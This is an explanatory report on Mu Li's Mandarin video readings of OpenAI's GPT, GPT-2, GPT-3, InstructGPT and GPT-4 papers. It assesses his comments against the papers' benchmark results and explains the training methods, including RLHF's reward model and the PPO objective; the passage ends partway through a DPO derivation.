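# Mu Li's video readings of GPT, InstructGPT and the GPT-4 report

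## Mu Li, his channel and the record of the videos

Mu Li (李沐) is a machine-learning researcher, textbook author and co-founder of the start-up Boson AI. Chinese-speaking students probably know him best as a teacher. In October 2021 his channel began publishing long Mandarin videos in which a presenter explains and evaluates one AI paper, section by section. The Chinese name for the format is 论文精读 ("close reading of papers").

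Three of the videos cover language models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. The first video, from March 2022, covers the papers on GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which OpenAI kept the same simple training method and made the model larger each time. The second, from December 2022, covers InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI retrained with the help of human ratings. The third, from March 2023, covers OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which gives results but withholds the method. Viewers of all three have to weigh, in turn, benchmark scores, people's preferences between answers, and a company's account of its own product.

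### Research, a textbook and a start-up

Li studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. His early research was on how to train one model on many machines at once. His best-known paper on this, *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (2014), divides the machines into servers and workers. The servers hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each worker holds a slice of the data. It fetches the weights it needs, calculates which small changes would reduce the model's error on its slice, and sends those changes back. Workers do not have to wait for each other at every step, so one slow machine does not stall the rest, but some workers calculate with slightly out-of-date weights.

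Alex Smola, a co-author of that paper, worked with Li at nearly every later stage of Li's career. According to *Alex SMOLA*, a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), Smola was a professor at Carnegie Mellon from 2013 to 2017 and co-founded Marianas Labs in 2015. Li was also a co-founder and the company's chief technology officer. Both then went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where Li became a senior principal scientist. With Aston Zhang and Zachary Lipton, they also wrote *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook that combines explanation, mathematics and runnable code. Lecturers still teach from it. For example, Ontario Tech University's *Transformer Models* (2026), a lesson on GPT and three related designs, takes its notation from the book's eleventh chapter.

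Boson AI came next. According to SCAI, Smola left AWS in 2023 after seven years and founded the company to explore large language models for interaction with users. *Shuai Zheng*, the personal page of another founder, lists a job at AWS ending in February 2023 and one at Boson AI starting in March 2023. Other engineers made the same move, including Liu, whose earlier work includes the deep-learning systems MXNet and TVM (*Yizhi Liu*).

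The month Li himself left Amazon is less certain. The bibliographic entry *Mu Li* still lists Amazon as his employer, but it also includes papers from 2025 on judging synthetic speech and on language models as engines for role-playing games. Boson AI released a role-playing chat model in 2024, so the papers fit the start-up much better than they fit Amazon, and the affiliation is probably out of date.

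Li's stake in language models changed between the videos. In March 2022 he was a scientist at Amazon, which rents out computers for training models and was also training large ones itself. Zheng, who led that work across the company, mentions models with hundreds of billions of parameters (individual weights). By the time of the InstructGPT video, at the end of December 2022, Li's own research was moving towards language models. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* appeared about five weeks later, in February 2023, with Li and Smola among its authors and AWS as the affiliation, according to *ChatGPT Papers* (2023), an annotated reading list by a Chinese learner. The work must have been under way while the channel was preparing its video.

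The GPT-4 video dates from the same month that Zheng gives for the start of Boson AI. From then on, Li had a financial and reputational stake in language models. A founder has good reason to tell an audience that these models matter, and to dislike it when the market leader stops publishing its methods. Readers can allow for this interest and still value Li's expertise, since he knows better than most viewers what it costs to train such a model.

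### The channel and its three GPT videos

The project's main page is on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents. The page's title means roughly "paragraph-by-paragraph close readings of classic and new deep-learning papers". The page is mainly a list, and each row gives a date, a link to the paper, the video's length, and links to the video on Bilibili, YouTube or both. Ecosyste.ms' *深度学习经典、新论文逐段精读* preserves a copy of the list in which the newest row is the GPT-4 video.

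The channel covered AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, in two videos in October 2021, one of 20 minutes and another of 55 minutes the next day. It did the same a week later for ResNet, a later image network. After that, most papers got a single video of about an hour. The papers range widely, from protein folding and graph networks to video recognition and speech. Some videos cover other material, such as an 80-minute video in March 2022 on Stanford's annual AI Index report. Li's own specialism shows most clearly in the spring of 2022, when the channel covered five papers on training across many machines in about two months. The first of these videos, on 21 April, covered his parameter server paper and ran 1:37:40, longer than any of the three videos on OpenAI's GPT models.

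Dates and lengths for those three are as follows.

| Video | Date | Length | Release of the papers | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 3 March 2022 | 1:29:58 | June 2018, February 2019, May 2020 | 21 months after GPT-3 |
| InstructGPT | 29 December 2022 | 1:07:10 | 4 March 2022 | nearly 10 months |
| GPT-4 | 30 March 2023 | 1:20:38 | 15 March 2023 | 15 days |

The "close" readings differ from row to row in how much time each paper gets. The March 2022 video covers three papers in 90 minutes, or about half an hour each. InstructGPT gets 67 minutes, though the paper is long, with 20 pages of main text and 48 of appendix by the count in *ChatGPT Papers*.

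The intervals affect how much credit a forecast deserves. When the channel's GPT-3 video came out, the model had been public for almost two years, so researchers had had time to find its weaknesses. ChatGPT was still nearly nine months away, so any prediction in the video about the commercial use of such models would have been a real one. OpenAI had announced InstructGPT that January, but the paper came out one day after the video, according to *InstructGPT*, a page of study notes on the paper.

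By 29 December 2022 that had changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it reached a million users in five days. OpenAI described it as a sibling of InstructGPT but published no paper on it, so anyone who wanted to know how ChatGPT worked had to read the InstructGPT paper. That is very likely why the channel covered a ten-month-old paper at that point. Enthusiasm for the method in late December 2022 shows less foresight than the same enthusiasm would have shown in March.

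The channel covered GPT-4 as news. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) submitted *GPT-4 Technical Report* on 15 March and kept revising it until March 2024, so the wording now online may differ in places from the version the presenter had. The project list links to the paper for InstructGPT, but for GPT-4 it links to OpenAI's web page about the model.

The number of viewers is hard to establish because the list fetches its view counts live from the video sites and keeps no record of them. SourcePulse's *paper-reading*, an automatically generated profile of the project, gives 33,426 GitHub stars as of June 2026, which are bookmarks for the whole series. The project gained 275 of them in the preceding 30 days, after a year without any update, so newcomers were still finding it. The profile describes the intended audience as researchers, engineers and students, and gives the coverage as 32 of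 a planned 67 papers. *AIGC全景总览*, a Chinese guide to generative AI by 飞书用户7871, last revised in January 2024, sends readers who want help with papers to "Teacher Li Mu's" series.

### Who speaks, and which sources count

Yi Zhu (朱毅), who worked with Li and Smola at Amazon and later joined Boson AI, presented some of the videos in the series. The project list has no column for the speaker. Viewers generally credit Li with the GPT-to-GPT-3 and InstructGPT videos, and there is no recorded evidence that anyone else presented them.

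It is still unclear whether Li or Zhu presents the GPT-4 video. The evidence for Zhu is circumstantial. He researches video understanding and models that combine images with text, and GPT-4 accepts both. But the video also follows earlier language-model readings that viewers associate with Li. Neither point is strong enough to decide between them, so this report attributes opinions from the video to "the presenter". The presenter's identity matters less to the question of commercial interest, because both candidates ended up at the same start-up, although it is unclear when Zhu joined.

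None of the three videos has a known public transcript, so the ranking of sources matters. The best evidence of what a presenter said is the recording itself or a faithful transcript of it, followed by Li's own writing, including the one-line descriptions of papers in the project list, and then viewers' notes. Words can be quoted as Li's if they come from his own writing or from a recording where he is the speaker. Viewers' notes can support only the weaker claim that somebody understood him to hold a view.

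*ChatGPT Papers* shows how much can go wrong in notes. Its entry on AlphaCode, a program-writing system from the AI company DeepMind, attributes an opinion to 沐神, a fans' nickname for Li: that the AlphaCode paper was less sincere than OpenAI's paper on its own system, Codex, and contained more self-praise. He may well have said something like it, but the learner created the document 18 months after the channel's 44-minute AlphaCode video came out, and only one sentence of opinion remains. The entry on InstructGPT is worse because it doesn't make clear who is speaking. It summarizes the method, then says that "I" had a similar idea some years ago when trying to build something practical. The "I" is probably the note-taker, but a careless reader could easily take this to mean that Mu Li had thought of RLHF, the human-feedback method in the InstructGPT paper, before OpenAI did.

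### How a language model learns

The papers share a small vocabulary, and one invented restaurant review is enough to explain it. Take the text "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. I will not be coming". A language model handles it as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token it knows a probability of coming next. Suppose the review really continued with "back". If the model gave "back" a probability of 0.7, its error on that token is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it gave "back" only 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Training nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the error smaller. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the total that training tries to reduce is

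L = − Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

Next-token prediction penalises the model, at each position, for assigning too little probability to the token that actually came next, given everything before it.

**Pretraining** means doing this over a very large body of text before adapting the model to any task. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is simply the next token. *Pretraining* (Yang, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course on language processing, includes learning without labelled data and using large, varied datasets among its central ideas. The review suggests why guessing tokens might teach a model something useful. "Back" is a good guess only after an unhappy meal or something like it, so a model that registers the diner's mood will predict better.

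A model that predicts text well may still not do what a user asks. Given a question about the soup, a pretrained model may continue with a second question, as in a list of exercises. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it acknowledged that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely perform the task a user has in mind.

Suppose someone wants to sort reviews into positive and negative. With **fine-tuning**, they label a few thousand reviews and continue training the model on them. This changes the model's weights and specializes it for this task. A different task needs another labelled set and another round of training.

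In **zero-shot** testing, the tester puts the review into the model's input, adds "Is this review positive or negative?" and checks which token is most likely next. In **few-shot** testing, the input also contains several other reviews with their correct answers, placed before the one being tested. Schütze (2023), in *GPT3*, lecture slides from Munich, marks both kinds with the phrase "no gradient update", which means that the test doesn't change the model's weights. The model therefore retains nothing from the examples once they are no longer in its input.

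Fine-tuned and few-shot scores on the same benchmark are not directly comparable, because a fine-tuned model may have trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-3 was typically given between ten and a hundred in its few-shot tests.

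## GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3: benchmark scores and the bet on scale

Between June 2018 and May 2020, OpenAI published papers on three models of nearly the same design. GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT separately for each task, tested GPT-2 zero-shot, and focused on few-shot tests for GPT-3, so comparing scores between the papers shows little about the effect of size alone. The best evidence on size is in the GPT-3 paper, for which OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text and gave them the same tests.

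Most of the surviving record of Mu Li's comments on these papers comes from *GPT1-3*, the notes Ryan Li (2022) took while following the March 2022 video. Ryan Li admits to not having read the papers. The opinions in the notes are probably Mu Li's, but the wording is Ryan Li's, and the errors may be too. Ryan Li writes that GPT-3 grew "10 times" to 175 billion parameters, but it has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI's tenfold comparison was with the largest earlier model of the same general type.

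### GPT and the contest with BERT

GPT uses the decoder half of the Transformer, a network design that Google developed for machine translation. Each position in a Transformer gathers information from other positions in the text. The decoder blocks access to everything to the right, so the model cannot use the word it has to predict. GPT has 12 decoder layers. OpenAI pretrained it on BooksCorpus, a collection of books with about 800 million words. The objective, L₁, is the next-token error from the restaurant review with its sign reversed, so training maximizes it. The only other change is that the model uses a fixed number of earlier tokens, k, instead of all of them.

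Fine-tuning then uses labelled examples, each with tokens x¹ to xᵐ and a label y:

L₂(C) = Σ log P(y | x¹, …, xᵐ)

OpenAI found that continuing next-token prediction at this stage helped, so it maximised L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, where λ is the weight on next-token prediction. With the restaurant reviews, the model would learn to output "negative" while still being trained to predict the words of the review.

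Earlier systems often pretrained only the vectors that represent single words, so researchers had to build a new network on top for each task. GPT needed only one extra output layer for each task. To have GPT judge whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI joined the two sentences with a marker between them, without changing the rest of the network's design. GPT beat the best published results on 9 of 12 tasks.

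Four months later Google's BERT beat GPT. BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In "The soup was ___ and the waiter was rude. I will not be coming back", BERT can use the rude waiter and the decision not to return, while GPT has to predict the missing word from "The soup was" alone. Ryan Li records this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and concludes from the video that BERT does better at equal size because its task is easier, but that GPT has far more potential because its task is harder. The difficulty also helps explain why OpenAI needed years and a much larger model to get an impressive result.

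The claim about difficulty holds up, because extra context cannot, on average, make a missing word harder to predict. But the models compared at equal size also differ in their training data. Google trained BERT on BooksCorpus plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, about four times as much text as GPT had. Some of BERT's lead may come from the additional text, and the scores do not show how much.

The claim about potential is harder to test, since OpenAI did not train a gap-filling model with 175 billion parameters to compare with GPT-3. Gap-filling models also kept their lead on StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a five-sentence story, where a fine-tuned system based on BERT scored about four points higher than GPT-3. The video came out long after GPT-3, so Li's remark about potential was an explanation of something that had largely happened already.

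According to the notes, Mu Li rated GPT above BERT for novelty despite GPT's lower scores. That seems fair, since GPT came first and already combined a pretrained Transformer with light fine-tuning.

### GPT-2 and the turn to zero-shot testing

GPT-2 had nearly the same architecture as GPT, but about 13 times as many parameters and a new dataset, WebText. OpenAI built WebText from 45 million links shared on Reddit, which yielded 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

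Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 could not learn what special markers meant, so OpenAI wrote the task into the input as ordinary language. For translation, the input names the task and gives the English text, and the model continues with the French. This can work because web pages already contain similar sequences, such as a French phrase followed by an explanation in English. OpenAI had tried to filter other languages out of WebText, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, but GPT-2 still learned to translate a little.

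GPT-2's results were poor on most tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives two of them as a reason for more work. GPT-2 correctly answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On CoQA, which tests questions in a conversation about a passage, it scored 55 on a measure of word overlap, more than 35 points behind the best system.

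According to Ryan Li's notes, OpenAI switched to zero-shot tests because the larger model had no significant lead over BERT and the company needed another selling point. This is a plausible guess about motive. The notes also contain some evidence for a less cynical reading. The GPT paper had already included zero-shot tests near its end, and the GPT-2 paper argued that systems trained on one dataset for one task generalise badly. OpenAI may well have believed in the idea and also seen that it made a better selling point.

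According to the notes, Mu Li considered GPT-2 highly novel but not very effective. The paper mattered because its scores improved with model size. OpenAI had trained four sizes, and scores on the four tasks in the notes were still rising at the largest. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) traces the decision to build GPT-3 to the same pattern in perplexity, which fell as GPT-2 grew. Perplexity is e raised to the average error per token, and it behaves like the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The bet on scale rested on these trends, since the 2019 results themselves would have persuaded few people.

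### GPT-3, one benchmark at a time

For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of raw data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering it for quality and removing near-duplicates left 570 gigabytes, about 14 times the size of GPT-2's dataset. *【文献阅读】GPT* (2023), a set of Chinese study notes, lists 5 gigabytes for GPT, 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 45 terabytes for GPT-3, but the GPT-3 figure is the size of the data before filtering.

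OpenAI then added books, Wikipedia and a larger WebText, and sampled the better sources more often. Common Crawl made up about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix, and the model trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models on this mix, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each for 300 billion tokens. LAMBADA is a good benchmark for seeing the effect of size. The model reads a passage and must supply its last word. Suppose a passage ends "Dana's soup came cold, so she called the waiter and sent back the", and the answer is "soup". Nothing in the input indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a language model might reasonably continue with "cold", as in "cold soup", which is fine English but scores zero.

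The best earlier result was 68.0%, from Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. For the few-shot test, OpenAI rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved examples before each one, so the model could infer that the answer should be a single word. The score rose to 86.4%. With only one solved example it was 72.5%, and models of every size did worse with one example than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that one example may not be enough for a model to recognise the pattern.

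On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. Given examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model outscored Turing-NLG, which has more than six times as many parameters. A good part of the advance on LAMBADA therefore came from a better prompt format, which only the larger models could use. The zero-shot test also used a different layout, so the 10-point gain reflects both the examples and the fill-in-the-blank layout.

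Critics had already used LAMBADA to argue against relying on scale. They noted that going from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters raised the score by only 1.5 points, and concluded that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3's zero-shot score was 8 points above the old record. The critics had weak evidence for a claim about orders of magnitude, because they had extrapolated from two models from different companies.

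Other benchmarks were less kind to GPT-3. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
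| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

On the three sets of factual questions, the best earlier system could look things up in 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could not. That makes its TriviaQA result impressive and its gap on Natural Questions easier to excuse. GPT-3 was more clearly weak on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues report that it struggled there even when given examples.

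OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, including a significant minority of LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues estimate that this had a negligible effect on the LAMBADA score. They could not check this by retraining without the overlap because it would have cost too much.

### Mu Li on GPT-3's novelty, cost and limits

By Ryan Li's account, Mu Li judged papers in the video by their topic, effectiveness and novelty. Mu Li considered GPT-2 novel but not very effective. In his view, GPT-3 was meant to be more effective, and OpenAI relaxed the test from zero-shot to few-shot to achieve this. The GPT-3 paper supports this reading. Brown and colleagues call their approach a "relatively straightforward scaling up" and describe their use of examples in the input as similar to GPT-2's.

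*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) used an old method, but its result was a surprise. The reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, open with a referee who expected the paper to be "seminal" for what it revealed about the possibilities of language models.

The notes are less convincing on few-shot learning, which they describe as not commonly used for two reasons. A model can use only the examples that fit in its input (2,048 tokens in GPT-3), so it could not make use of thousands of translated sentences. The user also has to supply the same examples again with each new request. Both points were correct in 2022, and the second still applies to any model whose weights stay fixed.

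But they did not stop people from using examples and instructions in the input. Mu Li's textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), calls such prompting an "exciting prospect" in a passage that cites work from 2022. It mentions chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user's examples include reasoning steps and the model then writes out its own. The textbook is better evidence of Mu Li's considered view than a viewer's notes, though he wrote it with others.

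On cost, the notes pick out the right curve. Across the GPT-3 models the error fell roughly as a power law in compute:

L ∝ C^(−α)

With α at 0.05, about the slope for GPT-3, each further 10% reduction in error takes about eight times as much compute. According to the notes, this is a major problem for machine learning, and the models' size makes them hard for anyone else to reproduce.

The notes also list limitations that OpenAI had acknowledged, which the video seems to have presented without ranking. GPT-3's longer texts tended to repeat themselves. Training gave every token equal weight, even common words that carry little meaning. The model had no exposure to video or the physical world, and nobody could explain well how it produced its outputs.

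### What a curve across sizes can establish

The eight GPT-3 models are good evidence that scores rise with model size, because OpenAI trained them all with the same method, data mix and number of tokens. On most tasks, the rise was fairly smooth. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy climbed steadily and few-shot accuracy climbed faster, although Brown and colleagues warn against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Ryan Li's notes illustrate the trend with a less careful comparison, in which GPT-3 with examples is nearly twice as accurate as a GPT-2-sized model without them, so the gap reflects both the larger model and the added examples.

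The cause of the trend is harder to identify. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters also used roughly ten times the compute, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also does not show that 175 billion parameters was a sensible way to spend the money. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Within a month of the video, the AI company DeepMind presented Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outscored GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks. Mu Li's account of a hard objective pushing OpenAI towards ever larger models therefore omits the important point that more text could partly substitute for more parameters.

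The real gamble was assuming that the scaling trend would continue. The GPT-3 models followed an earlier power law across two more orders of magnitude of compute with little deviation, which made a further extension plausible but did not guarantee it. The curve also describes prediction error and test scores, which are different from usefulness to people. When OpenAI later paid people to compare answers, they preferred those of a far smaller InstructGPT model to GPT-3's.

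The benchmark scores support Mu Li's judgment that GPT-3 delivered the effectiveness GPT-2 lacked, at a steeply higher cost. His explanation of why the bet on scale worked went beyond what the scores could support.

### The 2024 talk and scaling since

Mu Li returned to the subject in a 2024 talk at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, when he was running Boson AI and paying for compute himself. He discussed models in terms of compute, data and algorithms. According to a second-hand account, he gave data the leading role, saying that it sets the upper limit on what a model can do, while algorithms set the lower limit. For a start-up, he ranked good data first and computing power second. He credited Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with investing heavily in data and doing it well.

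He was angry that Nvidia's dominance of the market for GPUs, the chips used for training, could push their cost to half of a start-up's spending. He thought artificial general intelligence was still far off, because models learned by cramming and could not yet teach themselves. He said that language models were machine learning on a much larger scale, and that people should take them seriously without making a myth of them.

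None of these points has a date, so nobody can strictly score them as forecasts, but readers can still compare them with what happened next.

Zha (2026), an Amazon researcher, says in the June seminar *Research Problems in Pretraining* that loss curves still follow a remarkably clean power law, six years after GPT-3. But Zha adds that practitioners make many of their choices by intuition, and that each one costs millions of dollars in compute and takes months of GPU time. This supports the complaint about cost, as does the growth of the hardware. Hoefler (2025), in *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models*, puts the largest training clusters at over 100,000 GPUs.

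The emphasis on data has also held up, though specialists disagree about how much the supply of data limits models. In Yicai Global's *LLMs Are Far From Reaching Technical Limits, Chinese AI Experts Say*, one practitioner complains that the supply of text has not kept pace with the models. He Conghui of the Shanghai AI Laboratory replies that usable data has not run out and that better quality can make training more efficient. His position is close to Mu Li's, and OpenAI had acted on a similar view in 2020 when it sampled Wikipedia more heavily than Common Crawl.

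The remark about cramming has held up least well. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), an account of a January discussion among Chinese developers, describes a shift towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. People still choose the problems and build the checkers, but the model learns from its own attempts as well as from other people's text. Learning from its own attempts is at least part of what Mu Li had found missing.

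The same discussion had moved on from chat to agents, models that carry out complex tasks in real settings. By late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still machine learning on a larger scale, as he said, but this has put very little limit on what they can do. Pretraining on more data with more compute gave them their base, and later training added much of the rest, so not all of their success can be credited to the bet on scale that OpenAI made with GPT-3.

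## InstructGPT: human ratings and the value of alignment for usefulness

InstructGPT is an early example of how much further training can improve a pretrained model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback and found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the aim as alignment, which means closing the gap between predicting text and acting as users intend. For them, an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless.

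One hand-picked example in the InstructGPT paper is a French prompt (the text a user types in) asking for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, or labellers, through Upwork and Scale AI. Most of the prompts they worked on came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website.

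In the first step, **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, labellers wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The training still reduces next-token error, but on the labellers' answers. When the prompt is a restaurant owner's request for a reply to the review about the cold soup, the model learns to give a high probability to the tokens of a good reply.

The second step produced a **reward model**. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI took a 6-billion-parameter SFT model, removed the layer that outputs token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single score instead. For a prompt x with K ranked answers, the loss is

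loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) Σ ln σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

Here r_θ(x, y) is the score that the reward model, with weights θ, gives to answer y for prompt x. The sum runs over every pair of answers, where y_w is the answer the labeller ranked higher and y_l is the other. C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training averages this loss over all the prompts.

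Suppose a labeller ranks nine candidate replies to the restaurant owner's request, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. In one pair, reply A apologises and offers a refund, reply B advises the customer to order salad next time, and the labeller ranks A higher. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the model gives a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer A, and the pair adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the sum. If the scores were swapped, A's chance would be 27% and the pair would add 1.31, so training would push A's score up and B's down.

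Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own written answers averaged 0. It also had to keep the 36 pairs together during training. Each reply appears in eight of them, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

The third step was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model gets one of 31,000 prompts and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO then makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. Nobody writes or ranks anything at this stage. The quantity to maximise is

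objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β ln( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π_φ(x′) ]

π_φ is the model in training, with weights φ, and π_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model it started from. Each assigns a probability to answer y given prompt x. The first average, E, covers the prompts and the answers that the model in training gives to them. The log ratio is a penalty for drift, and β sets its weight. The reward model has learned to judge only certain kinds of answer, so without the penalty, training could steer the model towards strange text that happens to score well. In the last term, x′ is ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets how much its prediction counts.

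Suppose a reply scores 2.0 and is 20 times as likely under the new model as under the SFT model. The natural log of 20 is about 3, so if β is 0.1 (an invented value), the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which lowers the score to 1.7.

### What the labellers preferred

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and the smallest InstructGPT won these comparisons more often than GPT-3 did, so human feedback made up for a hundredfold difference in size on these prompts. The effect of feedback is easier to see between models of the same size, so the table shows how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of that size. The margins of error are two to four points.

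| Compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT only | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

For the second row, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the paper's authors each spent an hour looking for such a prompt, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward-model score. The test prompts may still have favoured InstructGPT, since they came from people already using it. OpenAI therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same.

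FLAN and T0 are collections of public benchmark tasks with instructions added. Training on them helped less because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, customers used the models for classification and question answering only about 18% of the time, and for open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57% of the time. The benchmarks that established GPT-3's reputation therefore covered a minority of its use.

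Truthfulness also improved, though it is less clear by how much. In the introduction to the March 2022 version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the results section they call the improvement "small but significant", and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the peer-reviewed version they write only "more often". The figures are firmer for tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, against 41% for GPT-3.

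The gains in harmlessness were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. The advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These results fit a model that had mainly become better at following instructions.

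Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". Their remedy, the γ term in the objective, recovered most of the loss and raised InstructGPT's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Increasing β, the penalty for drift, worked less well.

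Alignment training took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. SFT on the largest model used 4.9 and reinforcement learning used 60, together less than 2% of pretraining. Those figures leave out the labellers' pay. Alignment also needed a pretrained model to start from, so it could not have replaced large-scale pretraining.

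### Mu Li on labelled data and reinforcement learning

The best available evidence of what Mu Li thought is a viewer's notes from February 2023, which list two comments under his name. The first is that InstructGPT is a practical technique for anyone who wants to build a product on a large language model, because they can label some data and quickly improve the model in the area they care about until it is good enough to use. The second is that reinforcement learning makes the system more complex and less stable, so perhaps one could label more data and simply fine-tune instead.

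The study notes in *InstructGPT* contain a view close to the first comment, although they don't name Mu Li. Their writer calls relying on scale a brute-force approach that gives poor control over detail. The training text may contain nothing on the subject a user needs, and the model may say things it shouldn't. The writer's solution is to label a little data and fine-tune the model. The agreement makes it somewhat more likely that the idea came from the video, but both note-takers could have taken it from the paper.

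Mu Li's judgment that the method was practical has held up well. The win rates and the small amount of compute required already supported it, and ChatGPT was a popular product by the time of the video. He also acted on this judgment at Boson AI, which built its 2024 role-playing model by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own data.

His doubt about reinforcement learning is harder to assess. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT-only model 73% of the time, but InstructGPT also had the benefit of rankings on 33,000 prompts, while the SFT model had only the written answers. OpenAI did not test Mu Li's alternative of spending the same labelling budget on more written answers. An early commentator in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* saw a similar gap and wanted researchers to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the preference data.

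Later methods partly bear him out. In rejection sampling, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* teaches as a step before full reinforcement learning, a reward model picks out the best of several answers and the language model then fine-tunes on them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model as well. Without the γ term, the model that maximises OpenAI's objective has a known form:

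π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

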